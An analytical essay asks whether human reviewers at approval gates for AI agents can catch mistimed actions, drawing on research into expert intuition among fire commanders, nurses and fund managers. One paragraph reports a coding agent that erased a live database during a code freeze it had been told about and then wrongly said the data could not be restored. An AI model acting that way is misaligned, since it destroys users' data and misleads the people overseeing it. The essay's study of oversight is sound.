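# When human reviewers can and cannot judge whether an AI agent's action is timely

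## Approval gates, timing and the conditions for trusting expert intuition

An AI agent is a program, now usually built around a language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as running commands, editing databases, sending messages and making payments. Companies that use agents often add approval gates, points where an agent must stop and get a person's approval before taking certain actions. This person is the reviewer.

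A reviewer has to judge whether an action makes sense at all and whether it makes sense now. A timely action happens while circumstances make it useful and safe. A mistimed action is one that would be acceptable at another moment. People who design agents often assume that reviewers will spot mistimed actions because people know what is going on around them. Psychologists have studied for some seventy years when experienced people judge well at a glance and when they only feel that they do, and this research offers a way to test that assumption.

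### What the reviewer has to answer

According to AWS documentation, an approval gate on Amazon's cloud platform pauses the agent just before a particular function runs and sends the function's name and parameter values to an application, which shows them to a person who approves or rejects the call. A variant called "return of control" hands the function call itself to the application, which can also check it, change the parameters or reject it.

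Microsoft's *Run modes*, the documentation for an agent that looks after servers, shows a typical approval request. The agent reports that a web service is slow because of high memory use, proposes to restart it, warns of 30 to 60 seconds of downtime and offers two buttons, Approve and Deny.

Suppose the service runs an online shop. The restart is harmless at three in the morning, but during a sale, a minute of downtime interrupts customers while they are paying, and some will not come back. The request can be worded identically both times, because it describes the memory problem and the downtime but not the sale. Refusing also carries risk. If the memory is about to run out, a reviewer who delays the restart until the sale ends may cause a crash during the sale.

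Approving the restart settles three questions at once. The first is whether this agent is permitted to restart this server. The second is whether the restart is correct, which depends on whether memory is the cause and whether a leak will fill it again within the hour. The third is whether now is the right time. A list of access rights can settle the question of permission, and Microsoft keeps permissions separate from approval in its product. Judging correctness requires a diagnosis, and judging timing requires knowledge of what else is happening, much of it nowhere near the server. A log entry that reads "approved" doesn't show which of these questions the reviewer considered.

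Official advice on where to put approval gates contains little about timing. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) suggests human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and anything the user has chosen to reserve. None of these categories depends on when the agent acts, so the reviewer has to notice unprompted if, for example, a restart comes at a bad time.

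### The claim under test

The strongest argument that people will notice bad timing comes from a software engineering blog post, tianpan.co's *The Agent That Scheduled Itself Into the Maintenance Window* (2026). In its example, an engineer on call at two in the morning does not restructure a database during a serious incident, or redeploy the payment service ten minutes before a release freeze, a period in which the team forbids changes to its software. She learned this not from a manual but from pinned messages, how nervous everyone was at the morning meeting, and something the database administrator mentioned over lunch. The post lists the kinds of knowledge she draws on, which include the calendar, freezes, open incidents, the health of outside services, missing approvals, and social facts such as who is on leave. By contrast, the agent has its instructions, the user's message and the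 output of its tools. A trade article, DZone's *Rise of Agentic SRE* (SRE is site reliability engineering, the work of keeping online services running), argues more briefly that people remain better at organisational context and at "deciding when not to act".

The claim being tested is that reviewers at an approval gate will catch mistimed actions because they know about freezes, meetings, moods and incidents that the agent cannot see.

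The claim is plausible, but neither piece measures how often reviewers catch such actions. The blog post's central incident also fits the claim rather badly. In July 2025 a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database with records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly reported that nobody could restore them. This happened during a code freeze, and the user had repeatedly told the agent about the freeze, according to the lecture slides in UT Austin's *Authorization Boundaries*. The agent therefore had the relevant fact, but the platform had no way to enforce the freeze. No person saw the command before it ran, so the case doesn't show whether a reviewer would have stopped it.

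The post on tianpan.co recommends turning most of this context into data, which weakens the claim further. A freeze, for example, becomes a record with a start time, an end time and a scope, and a check outside the model reads the record before any destructive command goes through. A reviewer then doesn't need to supply that information. The claim is strongest for knowledge that nobody wrote down, such as the remark over lunch, but a reviewer knows about that remark only if she was there.

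Guidance from AI developers is more cautious than the blog. In *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper OpenAI published in 2023, Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues call human approval "a standard way to limit egregious failures" and give a large irreversible payment as an example of an action that needs it. They acknowledge that a user may lack the context to understand what she is approving, and that a user with many requests must answer each one quickly and so thinks less about it. They leave open how to keep approval from becoming a "rubber stamp", perhaps with minimum review times, and how to evaluate whether the oversight is effective.

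Shavit and colleagues worry about a user who knows less than the agent, whereas the blog's confidence rests on an engineer who knows more. One person can fit both descriptions. She may know that a sale is on but not that restarting this service also takes down the checkout, and she needs both facts to catch the mistimed restart.

Asking also takes time, and the situation can change while the agent waits. If a reviewer says yes at 4:50, a freeze begins at 5:00 and the agent acts at 5:10, the approval is stale, meaning it was right when the reviewer gave it but no longer fits the situation. What the agent does while it waits, such as standing still, is called its fallback state. IMDA advises blocking the action by default if the human supervisor can't be reached. That is sensible for a payment but can leave a mess if a task is already half done. Shavit and colleagues give the example of an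 agent that halts after sending two of the five invitations to a meeting.

### When intuition deserves trust

A reviewer who has only a few seconds to approve or reject an action will rely on intuition, meaning a judgement that comes to mind without deliberate reasoning. Two traditions of psychological research on how far to trust such judgements long seemed to contradict each other. Kahneman and Klein, who came from opposing traditions, tried to settle the matter in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009).

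Researchers in naturalistic decision making, Gary Klein's field, study experts at work and tend to admire them. The field grew out of research on chess masters, who by one estimate recognise 50,000 to 100,000 patterns on sight and can therefore find a good move without calculating all the alternatives. Klein saw something similar in fire commanders and based his recognition-primed decision model on it. In this model, an expert recognises a situation, thinks of one fitting action and tests it by imagining it carried out.

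Daniel Kahneman's field, heuristics and biases, looks for errors in intuitive judgment. It traces back to a 1954 monograph by the psychologist Paul Meehl, who reviewed about 20 studies comparing simple statistical formulas with human forecasters, mostly clinical psychologists. The formulas were more accurate in almost every case. Kahneman had learned the same lesson in the Israeli army, where he assessed candidates for officer training. He had a strong sense of getting to know each man, but the training school's statistics showed that the assessments predicted next to nothing. He coined the term "illusion of validity" because that sense stayed just as strong after he saw the statistics.

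The two men expected to disagree but mostly agreed. Both accept Herbert Simon's definition of intuition, in which a cue in the situation gives the expert access to information in memory, and that information supplies the answer. In Simon's words, "Intuition is nothing more and nothing less than recognition." This definition implies two conditions: there must be something stable to recognise, and the person must have had a chance to learn it.

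Kahneman and Klein use "validity" to mean how stable the relation is, in a given environment, between the cues a person can observe and what happens next. A burning building very probably gives signs before it collapses. Long-range political events offer no such signs. Over about fifteen years, Philip Tetlock tracked experts' forecasts of such events and found that the experts did no better than untrained newspaper readers. Validity can be high even when outcomes are uncertain. Poker has high validity because good players reliably find the better bets, even though they lose many hands.

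The chance to learn means long practice with feedback, which is what a judge later learns about whether a judgement was right. Kahneman and Klein want that feedback to be rapid and unequivocal. Larrick and Feiler point out in *Expertise in Decision Making* that experience can give accurate feedback only if the task is predictable, so the two conditions are connected. The psychologist Robin Hogarth uses the meteorologist as his model case, in a passage Didau (2015) quotes in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*. She knows how weather systems develop, has plenty of current data, and soon finds out whether her forecast was right.

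The reviewer of server restarts gets patchier feedback. If she approves a restart and the checkout fails, she may hear about it within minutes. But she never finds out whether a restart she refused would have been fine, so her refusals teach her very little.

Misleading feedback can be worse than none, because people learn the wrong lesson from it. Hogarth calls settings with such feedback wicked environments. Kahneman and Klein retell an example that Hogarth took from the physician and essayist Lewis Thomas. In the early twentieth century, a hospital doctor seemed able to sense which patients on the ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked his hunches by feeling patients' tongues, but he did not wash his hands between patients, and his hunches came true because he was spreading the disease.

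A later definition, which Brooker (2019) quotes on his engineering blog, is more useful for approval gates. Under this definition, an environment is kind if the setting in which a person learns closely matches the setting in which she uses what she has learned, and wicked if it does not. Microsoft advises customers to keep the agent in review mode for two to four weeks and to let it act alone on the kinds of action they consistently approve. Four quiet weeks may well establish that the restarts are correct, but if there was no sale in that time, they provide no information about restarts during a sale. Microsoft does recommend review for production incidents in general, but a customer who follows the rule about consistent approvals could still switch review off just before the first busy day.

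Kahneman and Klein think confidence is a poor guide to whether a reviewer is out of her depth, because sound and unsound intuitions feel the same. They cite a well-known puzzle in which a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. Asked what the ball costs, nearly everybody thinks of 10 cents. The answer is 5 cents, which takes a few seconds to check, yet about half the students at top universities and 90% at somewhat less selective ones get it wrong. Confidence tends to depend on how well the pieces of information fit together, whatever their quality. This is a problem for approval gates because the information in an agent's request usually does fit together. For example, an agent might ask to restart a service because it is slow, memory use is high and a restart would free memory. That explanation seems complete and persuasive even though it doesn't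 take the date into account.

Expert reviewers are good at sensing when a situation is abnormal, an ability Kahneman and Klein regard as a mark of real expertise. An engineer who has watched the same service for years may feel that something is off tonight before she can say what. But she has to be looking at the service to feel this, and an approval message with two buttons shows her very little of it.

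### Which professions have it, and for which tasks

Professions differ in how far their members' judgement deserves trust, as we would expect if the environment matters this much. According to Kahneman and Klein, the psychologist James Shanteau reviewed the evidence in 1992 and found real expertise in livestock judges, astronomers, test pilots, soil judges, chess masters, physicists, mathematicians, accountants, grain inspectors, photo interpreters and insurance analysts. He found poor performance by experienced stockbrokers, clinical psychologists, psychiatrists, college admissions officers, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts.

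The people on the second list are probably no less clever or well trained than those on the first. In *Competence in experts*, Shanteau (1992) argued that competence depends on the expert's knowledge, psychological traits, cognitive skills and decision strategies, and on whether the task has suitable characteristics. He thought the two research traditions had reached opposite verdicts on experts largely because they had studied different tasks. Like Kahneman and Klein, he listed predictable outcomes and good feedback as favourable characteristics. He also listed tasks in which the thing being judged does not change, as is the case with soil or a photograph.

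Judgements of timing are by definition about changing situations. Whether it is a good time to restart a server, for example, can change from one moment to the next. Shanteau's criterion therefore counts against such judgements, but it does not rule out good ones, since test pilots are on the list of experts who perform well.

Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. Kahneman and Klein call this fractionated expertise, meaning real skill in some of a profession's tasks and little or none in others, and they believe it is the norm. Auditors can be good with hard data such as accounts receivable but much weaker at spotting signs of fraud. Weather forecasters predict temperature and rain better than hail. Kahneman stresses the danger that people carry confidence over from tasks they have mastered to those they have not, and that neither they nor onlookers can easily tell where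 their skill ends.

At an approval gate, a reviewer gives one answer that covers both whether an action is correct and whether it is timely, so skill at judging the first can easily be mistaken for skill at judging the second. The natural reviewer for a server restart, for example, is an engineer who knows servers. She may be able to tell a memory leak from a surge in traffic at a glance, but have no particular skill at knowing what the marketing department has planned for the afternoon.

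### When a rule does better than a person

The alternative to a reviewer is a mechanical rule. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies that compared clinicians' judgement with statistical or other mechanical methods of predicting human health and behaviour. Kahneman and Klein report that the mechanical method was better in 63 studies, the clinicians were better in 8, and there was no difference in 65. This count is at the end of the paper's range most favourable to mechanical methods. Depending on the analysis, the mechanical method had a substantial advantage in 33% to 47% of studies, and the clinicians had one in 6% to 16%. On average, mechanical methods were about 10% more accurate, and the judges' experience made no difference to the pattern.

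Extra context, at least of the impressionistic kind, does not reliably improve a judgement, although having more information is supposed to be the reviewer's advantage. These studies compared ways of combining information, but the clinicians often had more of it as well. In the studies that Meehl collected, the formulas used only part of what the clinicians knew and still outperformed them. Grove and colleagues also found that clinicians did relatively worse when the material included a clinical interview, where one would expect a perceptive person to pick up moods.

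This evidence does not apply to the release freeze, though, because the studies mostly involved weak and noisy cues. Kahneman and Klein note that the research has not found clinicians overlooking a highly valid cue that the formula used. They would not expect it to, because people are good at learning simple, strong cues. A reviewer who knows that a freeze is on will probably act on it, but a reviewer's feeling that the team seems tense today deserves suspicion.

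Kahneman and Klein conclude that algorithms clearly outperform people under two opposite conditions. One is very low validity, where the cues are so faint that people miss them or use them inconsistently. Their example is approving personal loans, where few borrowers default and the defaulters are hard to pick out. The other is very high validity, where the right answer is nearly always obvious and people fail only through lapses of attention, as with the automatic trains at airports. Checking for a freeze is a high-validity task, because anyone can do it but will eventually forget to.

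That leaves people the cases in between, where the cues are good but nobody has put them all into a rule. Kahneman and Klein set demanding conditions for using an algorithm. Its designers need confidence in their list of variables, a reliable measure of success, a body of similar cases, enough benefit to justify building it, and circumstances unlikely to change so much that the rule goes out of date. For the timing of agents' actions, the list of variables is the weak point. For example, a rule based on the freeze calendar and the incident feed doesn't account for a sale that somebody decided on this morning.

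### Measuring a reviewer

Comparing a reviewer with a rule requires both the detection rate, which is the share of bad actions each stops, and the false rejection rate, which is the share of good actions each stops. Neither rate means much alone, because a reviewer who refuses everything has a perfect detection rate and one who approves everything never rejects a good action.

In a hypothetical example, an agent proposes 1,000 restarts, of which 20 are mistimed. A reviewer stops 15 of the 20 mistimed restarts and 49 of the 980 good ones, so her detection rate is 75% and her false rejection rate is 5%. Of her 64 rejections, 49 are wrong. Someone who approved all 1,000 without reading them would have been right 98% of the time.

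Organisations rarely have these numbers, because they would need to know independently which actions were bad. IMDA suggests monitoring how often reviewers override the agent and how fast they respond, because few overrides or very quick answers may be signs of rubber-stamping. These are reasonable warning signs, but they don't measure a reviewer's skill. A reviewer who refused 64 of the 1,000 requests at random would have the same override rate as the reviewer above, but would on average stop only one or two of the 20 mistimed restarts. A low override rate is also what we would expect if the agent were very good.

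The difficulty grows with automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without enough checking. Kahneman and Klein cite evidence that human operators become more passive and less vigilant once an algorithm is in charge. In *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, Singapore's MDDI describes the bias as over-trusting a system that has performed reliably in the past, so good agents make the problem worse. If 20 of 1,000 restarts are mistimed, scattered at random, a reviewer who approves 50 requests in a row without reading them has a better than one-in-three chance of approving no mistimed restarts.

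## Fire commanders and neonatal nurses

The best evidence that experienced people can sense when the timing is wrong comes from firefighting and newborn care. A fire commander has to decide when to pull a crew out of a burning building, and a neonatal intensive care nurse has to decide when a baby who looks slightly off needs a doctor. In both jobs, waiting too long can kill, but acting too early can let the house burn down or make a healthy baby miss feeds.

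### How fire commanders decide

Klein's recognition-primed decision model came out of interviews that he and two colleagues held in 1985 for the US Army, which wanted to know how skilled people decide under extreme time pressure. They presented their first results in 1986, and *Rapid Decision Making on the Fire Ground* (Klein, Calderwood and Clinton-Cirocco, 1988) gives the full account. It draws on interviews with 26 fire officers who had an average of 23 years' experience. Each officer described a difficult incident from beginning to end. The interviewers then laid the events out on a timeline and, at every point where he could have acted differently, asked what he had noticed, what else he had considered and how long he had taken.

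The interviews covered 156 decisions from 32 incidents. Officers estimated that 132 of these decisions took less than a minute. The researchers had expected officers to save time by comparing only two options, but officers compared options in fewer than 12% of decisions. In 127 decisions, the officer recognised a familiar type of situation and knew what to do. Officers rarely felt that they had decided anything, and the interviewers sometimes had to suggest alternatives that a foolish beginner might have tried.

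The model's central claim, according to *Recognition-Primed Decision Model* on Gary Klein's website, is that people can use experience to come up with a plausible option first, though not necessarily the best one. In one incident, a commander had to rescue a semi-conscious woman hanging from the supports of a road sign. In under a minute he thought of two standard harnesses, rejected each because it would have to go on from the front, and settled on a belt that firefighters use to clip themselves to ladders. The belt was made to fit over a firefighter's thick coat, so she slipped through it and fell, luckily into the arms of a crew below. He realised only afterwards that a plain rope would have been better.

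### One evacuation, step by step

Any beginner knows that a crew should leave before the roof or floor gives way. Klein and colleagues point out that this rule is useless to someone who can't tell when a collapse is about to happen. In their most famous case, a captain took his crew into the ground floor of a smoking house.

The commander saw flames shooting up in the next room and took this for an ordinary house fire with its source at the back. His crew sprayed the flames, which is the usual response to such a fire. Because he thought it was this type of fire, he expected the water to cool the room. But the room stayed intensely hot and was also strangely quiet, which did not fit his experience of how heat, noise and water go together. He could sense the heat and the quiet because he habitually left the ear flaps of his mask open. He ordered his men out, and soon afterwards part of the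 floor collapsed. The main fire was in the basement, which explains why the water had no effect and why a hot room could be quiet.

The captain had no idea what was wrong and put his order down to a "sixth sense". Klein and colleagues infer that he was reacting to the mismatch. If so, he noticed that the fire had stopped behaving like the one he thought he was fighting, but did not foresee the collapse. Noticing this was enough to justify his order, because leaving the building is a good response to almost any unexplained danger. A reviewer who feels vaguely uneasy has no equally safe choice. If she refuses to let a server be restarted, for example, it may run out of memory.

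In the model, an officer who doubts that the usual action fits will imagine carrying it out. The captain did not report doing this, and he had little time for it. A clearer example is a commander who found an unconscious driver trapped in a crashed car. The standard method was to cut the car open with a hydraulic tool, but he noticed that the roof supports had already snapped. He spent a few seconds picturing how his crew could push the roof off and lift the man out, went over the plan again, and gave the order. An officer considering an evacuation would picture the crew's way out and what the fire would do in the meantime.

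Some commanders also know when to hold back. At a fire in an apartment building, an acting district chief realised early that he would need a second wave of crews. He waited a few minutes before calling them because the first wave was still setting up and he wanted to avoid the confusion of too many units arriving together. He based the delay on his experience of how long crews take to get ready, not on any sign in the building. But he did not foresee the explosion that injured six firefighters shortly afterwards.

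### What the nurses noticed

In a 1993 study, Crandall and Getchell-Reiter used the same style of interview with nurses in neonatal intensive care. According to *Towards the Classification of Fireground Cues*, they interviewed 22 nurses, who had an average of 13 years' experience. Kahneman and Klein report that these nurses could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests came back positive, but could not at first explain how. When asked about particular cases, the nurses described a variety of cues, including some that had not appeared in any nursing or medical publication. A few of the cues were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who relied on her knowledge of adult patients could have drawn the wrong conclusion. Crandall and Gamblian confirmed the findings with nurses from a different hospital and turned them into a training programme for new nurses,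 which spread widely.

A follow-up study, *A Cognitive Task Analysis of NICU Nurses' Patient Assessment Skills* (Militello, 1995), describes such cues for a different disease, necrotising enterocolitis, in which part of a newborn's bowel dies. Militello interviewed 19 nurses at three hospitals. The disease kills 20% to 40% of the babies who get it, and its early signs are easy to mistake for those of an immature digestive system. Most babies in intensive care show some of these signs at some point. Nursing textbooks tended to list the signs without separating early from late ones.

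The nurses had learned the order in which to expect the signs. One or two early bowel signs, such as a swelling belly or traces of blood in the stool, made a nurse suspicious, and she looked for more. If two or more appeared along with signs of infection, such as a change in colour or activity, she would usually tell a doctor or the nurse in charge, so that feeding could stop while a doctor examined the baby. If the belly was hard or discoloured, or there was obvious blood in the stool, she called a doctor immediately. The nurses also checked each sign against the baby's own chart, because a sign that is alarming in one baby may have a harmless explanation in another.

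Much of this began as intuition but can be written down. Militello suggests that electronic charts should highlight an increase in girth, for example, and show changes over time. This is similar to turning a release freeze into a record that software can check. One item on the nurses' list, which they called the "look of the baby", is harder to turn into a record.

### Why these judgements can be good

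Fires and infections have physical causes that work much the same way from case to case, which is why Kahneman and Klein regard firefighting and medicine as fairly high-validity environments. Commanders and nurses also see many cases, and commanders add to their experience by imagining fires and talking about them with colleagues.

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses get feedback on both kinds of mistake. A commander may see a building collapse on a crew left inside too long, or can watch it stay up after pulling a crew out too early. A nurse can see tests come back clear after raising a false alarm, and sees the baby get worse, usually within days, after missing an infection. The feedback is imperfect, since the commander never learns whether five more minutes inside would have saved the house, but it is much better than the feedback a reviewer gets on refused restarts.

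Finally, commanders and nurses are usually there in person. The captain felt the heat on his ears. At a plastics factory, another commander expected the smoke to turn white within 30 to 60 seconds if his hoses were hitting the source of the fire. When it did not, he concluded that the fire was further inside. He could only have learned this by watching the smoke during that time.

### How strong the evidence is

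These studies provide fairly convincing evidence of what experts notice, but much less evidence of how often experts are right. Klein and colleagues state that they studied how commanders decide, not whether the decisions were correct, and they found errors of judgement in some incidents. They did not have the resources to formally test whether two people would classify the same decision the same way. Militello ran such a test on a sample, and the two raters agreed well on cues but only moderately on what the nurses had done.

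The choice of experts is also questionable. Kahneman and Klein acknowledge that researchers in Klein's field usually identify experts by asking their peers. Managers nominated Militello's experienced nurses, for example. To her surprise, these nurses used much the same strategies as the less experienced group. She suggests that two years on the job may be enough to learn these strategies. But the less experienced group had only five nurses, and the interviews may instead have been poor at distinguishing experts from other nurses.

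Stories collected afterwards can also change as they are retold. The captain described the floor collapse ten years after it happened. In the main text of the original report, the crew gets out and the floor falls within a minute. In *Training Incident Commanders for Decision Making*, an article in the trade magazine Fire Engineering, everyone is assembled outside for a minute before the collapse. But in the detailed account at the back of the original report, the captain is still in the house. He has sent one man out for a rest, the others think that man is missing, and the captain stays behind to find out where he is. As he reaches the window, the floor of the next room, through which his men left, gives way, and he jumps. His order is right in every version, but in this one it comes only just in time.

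People also remember hunches that came true better than ones that didn't. An officer is more likely to talk about an evacuation before a collapse than about one after which nothing happened. Militello asked nurses about hunches that had turned out wrong and cases they had missed, which helps, but she does not report how common either was. A nurse who suspected every baby would also have true stories about infections she caught early, so ruling out that possibility requires counting her false alarms too.

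Militello (2026), in *The Design, Development, and Application of Cognitive Task Analysis Methods*, describes a project that did measure performance, carried out with a children's hospital in Cincinnati, on recognising sepsis, the body's dangerous reaction to an infection. Eighteen doctors each went through three simulated cases of sepsis, and they recognised it in 19 of the 54 simulations, or 35%. The odds of recognising it were 2.6 times as high for experts as for novices, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.5 to 13.8, so the data are compatible with no advantage. The result does not refute the neonatal nurses, because the participants were doctors treating mannequins and the cases were deliberately subtle. But it does show that a convincing set of interviews reveals little about accuracy. Hospitals also still miss infections in newborns. The Children's Hospital Association's safety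 alert *Unrecognized Neonatal Sepsis* (2025) describes the signs as "highly varied and nonspecific" and the harm as ranging up to death.

Krasuski (2015), of Poland's national fire service college, challenges the fire research most directly in *Conditions for Normative Decision Making at the Fire Ground*. He grants that people are better than machines at reading a fire, but he calls their superiority as decision makers "questionable" and wants it tested against software that weighs the possible outcomes of each decision. He argues that commanding also involves calculating water, crews and time, which machines do faster and more accurately. He adds that Warsaw's most experienced commander had spent only 1,256 hours in command, whereas he believes skilled intuition takes tens of thousands. This last argument is weak, because Kahneman and Klein give 10,000 hours as an estimate for chess masters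 and add that most skills need less. The median fire in Klein's sample of difficult incidents took two hours to contain, and at that rate 1,256 hours is more than 600 fires.

Klein's side has replies to several of these criticisms. On memory, the interviewers looked first for rules and comparisons of options, and accepted another description only when the officer could not report either. They also picked difficult incidents, where careful comparison should be most common. Any bias should therefore have worked against their main finding. On peer ratings, Kahneman and Klein argue that colleagues can often see real differences in results, as when they agree that a fire would have spread less under another captain. Such ratings can separate good commanders from mediocre ones, but they can't show that a good commander would do better than a formula. Kahneman and Klein accept that an expert can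 do better than novices and still do worse than a formula.

Klein's side also disputes the standard of comparison. In *Decision Making in Action*, a 1993 collection edited by Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, Beach and Lipshitz argue that classical decision theory is the wrong standard for most human decisions. This makes practical sense in firefighting, since a commander with thirty seconds can't score every option on every criterion. Krasuski answers that sensors and software might now do this for the commander, but he only proposes a design for such a system and reports no comparison between the two. It therefore remains unproven whether commanders are better or worse than the alternatives. The interviews with the officers support the narrower conclusion that experienced people on the spot can notice real signs of danger that they may be unable to put into words. Klein and colleagues offered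 their data as a source of hypotheses, not as firm evidence for the model.

### Where the skill runs out

Klein and colleagues observed that fire commanders tend to fight fires for too long, because they aim to put the fire out and are reluctant to give up. One commander, however, abandoned the high-rise where a restaurant fire had started when the fire threatened a whole city block, to stop it at the surrounding alleys. A subordinate disagreed sharply and wanted to keep fighting the original fire.

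The skill also depends on the kind of fire. When a huge oil tank caught fire at a pumping station, chiefs from several small towns had never seen one like it. Klein and colleagues write that the chiefs "were reduced to the level of novices". For two days they argued over options, much as textbooks on decision making recommend, and made no progress. But they knew that they didn't know what to do. They took the third day off to plan and later brought in consultants who had handled fires of that size and saw at once what to do. This fits Klein's view that the experts he studies are less prone to overconfidence than those Kahneman studies, perhaps because their mistakes put them in personal danger.

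An unfamiliar situation is more dangerous when it looks familiar. Kahneman and Klein give the example of firefighters in a skyscraper where the heat shielding on the structural supports has been unexpectedly damaged. A commander judges how long a building will stand from experience with other buildings. One chief in the 1988 study knew that some part of a house is bound to give after 15 to 20 minutes of fire, and he added that the end of the operation would have been much riskier in another type of structure. If unseen damage shortens the time a skyscraper can stand, a commander who relies on experience will overestimate that time and may have no cue to warn him. A reviewer who has approved a hundred harmless restarts of a server is in a similar position if someone has since connected the checkout to it.

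### What a reviewer at a screen lacks

Even a very good engineer loses much of this skill at an approval gate, because she is not at the scene. At the plastics factory, the captain on the roof reported that it was becoming dangerous, but the commander was at the front, where he couldn't see the much larger wing behind. The captain thought the commander wasn't taking his report seriously, so he climbed down and repeated it face to face. The commander ordered the men off only after he had felt the spongy roof under his own feet. A written request from an agent gives the reviewer less information than a colleague's report would, and she often can't go and inspect the situation herself. She can open the graphs of traffic and payments, but only if somebody has built them and she has time.

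The trainers in Cincinnati found that the standard mannequins lacked some of the cues doctors rely on. They wrapped the mannequins' hands and feet in ice before a session, because cold limbs are a sign of poor circulation. Designers of approval screens would also have to find and supply missing cues, starting by interviewing engineers about what they notice when a restart would be a bad idea.

The other difference is that commanders come up with actions themselves. Klein and colleagues had a category for decisions in which an officer chose from options that someone else supplied, and none of the 156 decisions fell into it. A reviewer at an approval gate does something close to this, accepting or rejecting a single option. The research therefore offers little direct evidence that experts are good at deciding whether to approve proposals, even in the profession where the case for expert intuition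 is strongest.

One exchange from the study suggests how such approval can go wrong when a subordinate is confident, even if the commander has read the danger correctly. A chief inside a burning house heard the roof giving, felt bits of plaster falling, and ordered a lieutenant out of the attic. The lieutenant shouted back that he had found a good spot, and the chief replied, "Okay, but don't go any further." Then something fell, the lieutenant's helmet came flying down the stairs, and the chief and two others had to climb up after him. He was unhurt, and the roof collapsed not long after everyone had left the building.

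Klein and colleagues predicted, but did not test, that people under time pressure would either ignore decision aids that supply options or perform worse with them, while aids that help them understand the situation would be useful. If they are right, the engineer should see the current state of the shop and say what she would do before the approval screen shows that the agent wants to restart the server. That takes longer than pressing a button, so it is realistic only for a small number of requests.

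## Fund managers who buy well and sell badly

Fire commanders and neonatal nurses can find out about both kinds of mistake, but fund managers, who invest money for clients such as pension funds, mostly find out about one. Their decisions to buy and sell both depend on forecasting how a stock will do, but the stocks they buy stay in their reports while the ones they sell disappear. If feedback matters as much as Kahneman and Klein think, the managers should be better at buying than selling.

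*Selling Fast and Buying Slow* (Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues, 2021) found that fund managers buy well and sell badly, although the reason is less certain than the result. The study covers 783 portfolios worth $573 million on average, with 2.4 million purchases and 2.0 million sales between January 2000 and March 2016. The data came from Di Mascio's company, Inalytics, which analyses managers' decisions, mostly for the institutions that hire them. The average portfolio held 78 stocks and kept each for well over a year. Nearly all the managers picked stocks by studying accounts, talking to company executives and using their own judgement. The average portfolio beat its benchmark, usually a broad market index, by about 2.6% a year.

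### Comparing a sale with a random one

A manager who sells a stock that then doubles in price hasn't necessarily made a mistake, because she may have used the money to buy one that tripled. These managers hold little cash and can't borrow, so they usually pay for a purchase by selling something else. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues therefore judge managers' choices of what to sell by comparing each sale with a hypothetical sale of a randomly chosen holding from the same portfolio on the same day.

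Suppose a manager holds four stocks and sells $100,000 worth of stock A. Over the next year A rises by 8%, while B, C and D rise by 9%, 2% and 7%. If she had sold one of the other three at random, she would have given up a gain of 6% on average. By selling A she gave up 8%, so her choice cost her two percentage points, or $2,000. If A had risen by only 5%, the sale would count as a good one, even though the price rose after she sold. A purchase is compared with putting the same money into a random stock she already owns.

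In the 2021 version of the paper, after adjusting for differences in risk between the stocks, purchases beat the random alternative by 1.16 percentage points over the following year, and sales fell short of it by 0.8 percentage points. A typical sale of $100,000 therefore cost the client $800.

The finding that managers sell badly is more robust than the finding that they buy well, though the size of both effects varies with the version of the paper and the method. Chicago Booth's *Money Managers*, an article about an earlier draft, gives a gain of 75 basis points for purchases and a loss of 70 for sales. Across the 2021 paper's eleven main calculations, the loss from selling ranges from 49 to 104 basis points and the gain from buying from 46 to 145. The 46-point gain comes from leaving out the smallest 5% of stocks, and with a standard error of 24 it is barely distinguishable from zero.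 The 2021 abstract reports "clear evidence" of skill in buying, but Akepanidtaworn and colleagues (2023) dropped the word "clear" when they published the paper in the Journal of Finance.

### Why the sales go wrong

Ignorance alone can't explain a loss of 80 basis points. A manager with no idea which stock to sell would do about as well as one who sold at random, so something must be leading these managers to sell the wrong stocks.

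Akepanidtaworn and colleagues think managers have limited attention and spend most of it on buying. One manager told them that "selling is simply a cash raising exercise for the next buying idea". A manager who wants to raise cash quickly won't reconsider all 78 holdings. According to the paper, she looks at the ones whose recent returns stand out and, of those, sells the ones she believes in least.

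To check this, the researchers ranked the stocks in each portfolio by recent return and divided them into 20 groups. Managers were over 50% more likely to sell a stock from the best or worst group than one from the middle. Even among managers who held the same stock on the same day, a manager was more likely to sell it if its return stood out in their own portfolio. News about the company can't easily explain that difference, since it was the same for everyone. Managers paid little attention to past returns when they bought.

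The habit also seems to reduce returns. In the weeks when a manager sold the largest share of extreme performers, her sales did worse than random ones by 220 basis points over the next year. In the weeks when she sold the smallest share, the shortfall was 28 basis points, indistinguishable from zero. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues acknowledge that these are correlations, and that something else about the bad weeks may have caused both the habit and the shortfall.

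A better test uses the days when companies announce their earnings. Managers know these dates in advance and have good reason to look at a stock they own when its results come out. If they sell badly only because they aren't paying attention, they should sell that stock better on that day. Sales on announcement days beat the random alternative by 79 basis points over a year, only 5 less than purchases on those days. These sales did 154 basis points better than sales on other days, while purchases showed no detectable difference between announcement days and other days.

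This is good evidence that the managers can sell well, but it is weaker than it looks. The standard error on the 154 is 80, so the 95% confidence interval runs from about −3 to 311. The difference is clearer after nine months, at 205 with a standard error of 77. An announcement also brings news, which might improve a sale however closely the manager was watching before. Akepanidtaworn and colleagues expected no change in purchases, because they think managers already give those their full attention, and they found none. But the estimate for purchases has a standard error of 102, so they could have missed a sizeable improvement. The reasons for selling may also differ. A manager who sells on announcement day is probably reacting to the company's results, while on another day she may just need the money.

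### What the managers see afterwards

Missing feedback may help explain why highly paid professionals kept selling badly for years. In a draft of the paper, Akepanidtaworn, Di Mascio and colleagues (2019) point out that standard reports track the stocks a manager has bought. Hardly anyone works out how the stocks she sold have done compared with others she could have sold. One manager reported deleting a stock's name from the list of companies to research after selling it. In KUOW's *Why Even The Most Elite Investors Do Dumb Things When Investing*, Schmidt, another of the researchers, suggests a social reason: a clever purchase makes a good story to tell a client over dinner.

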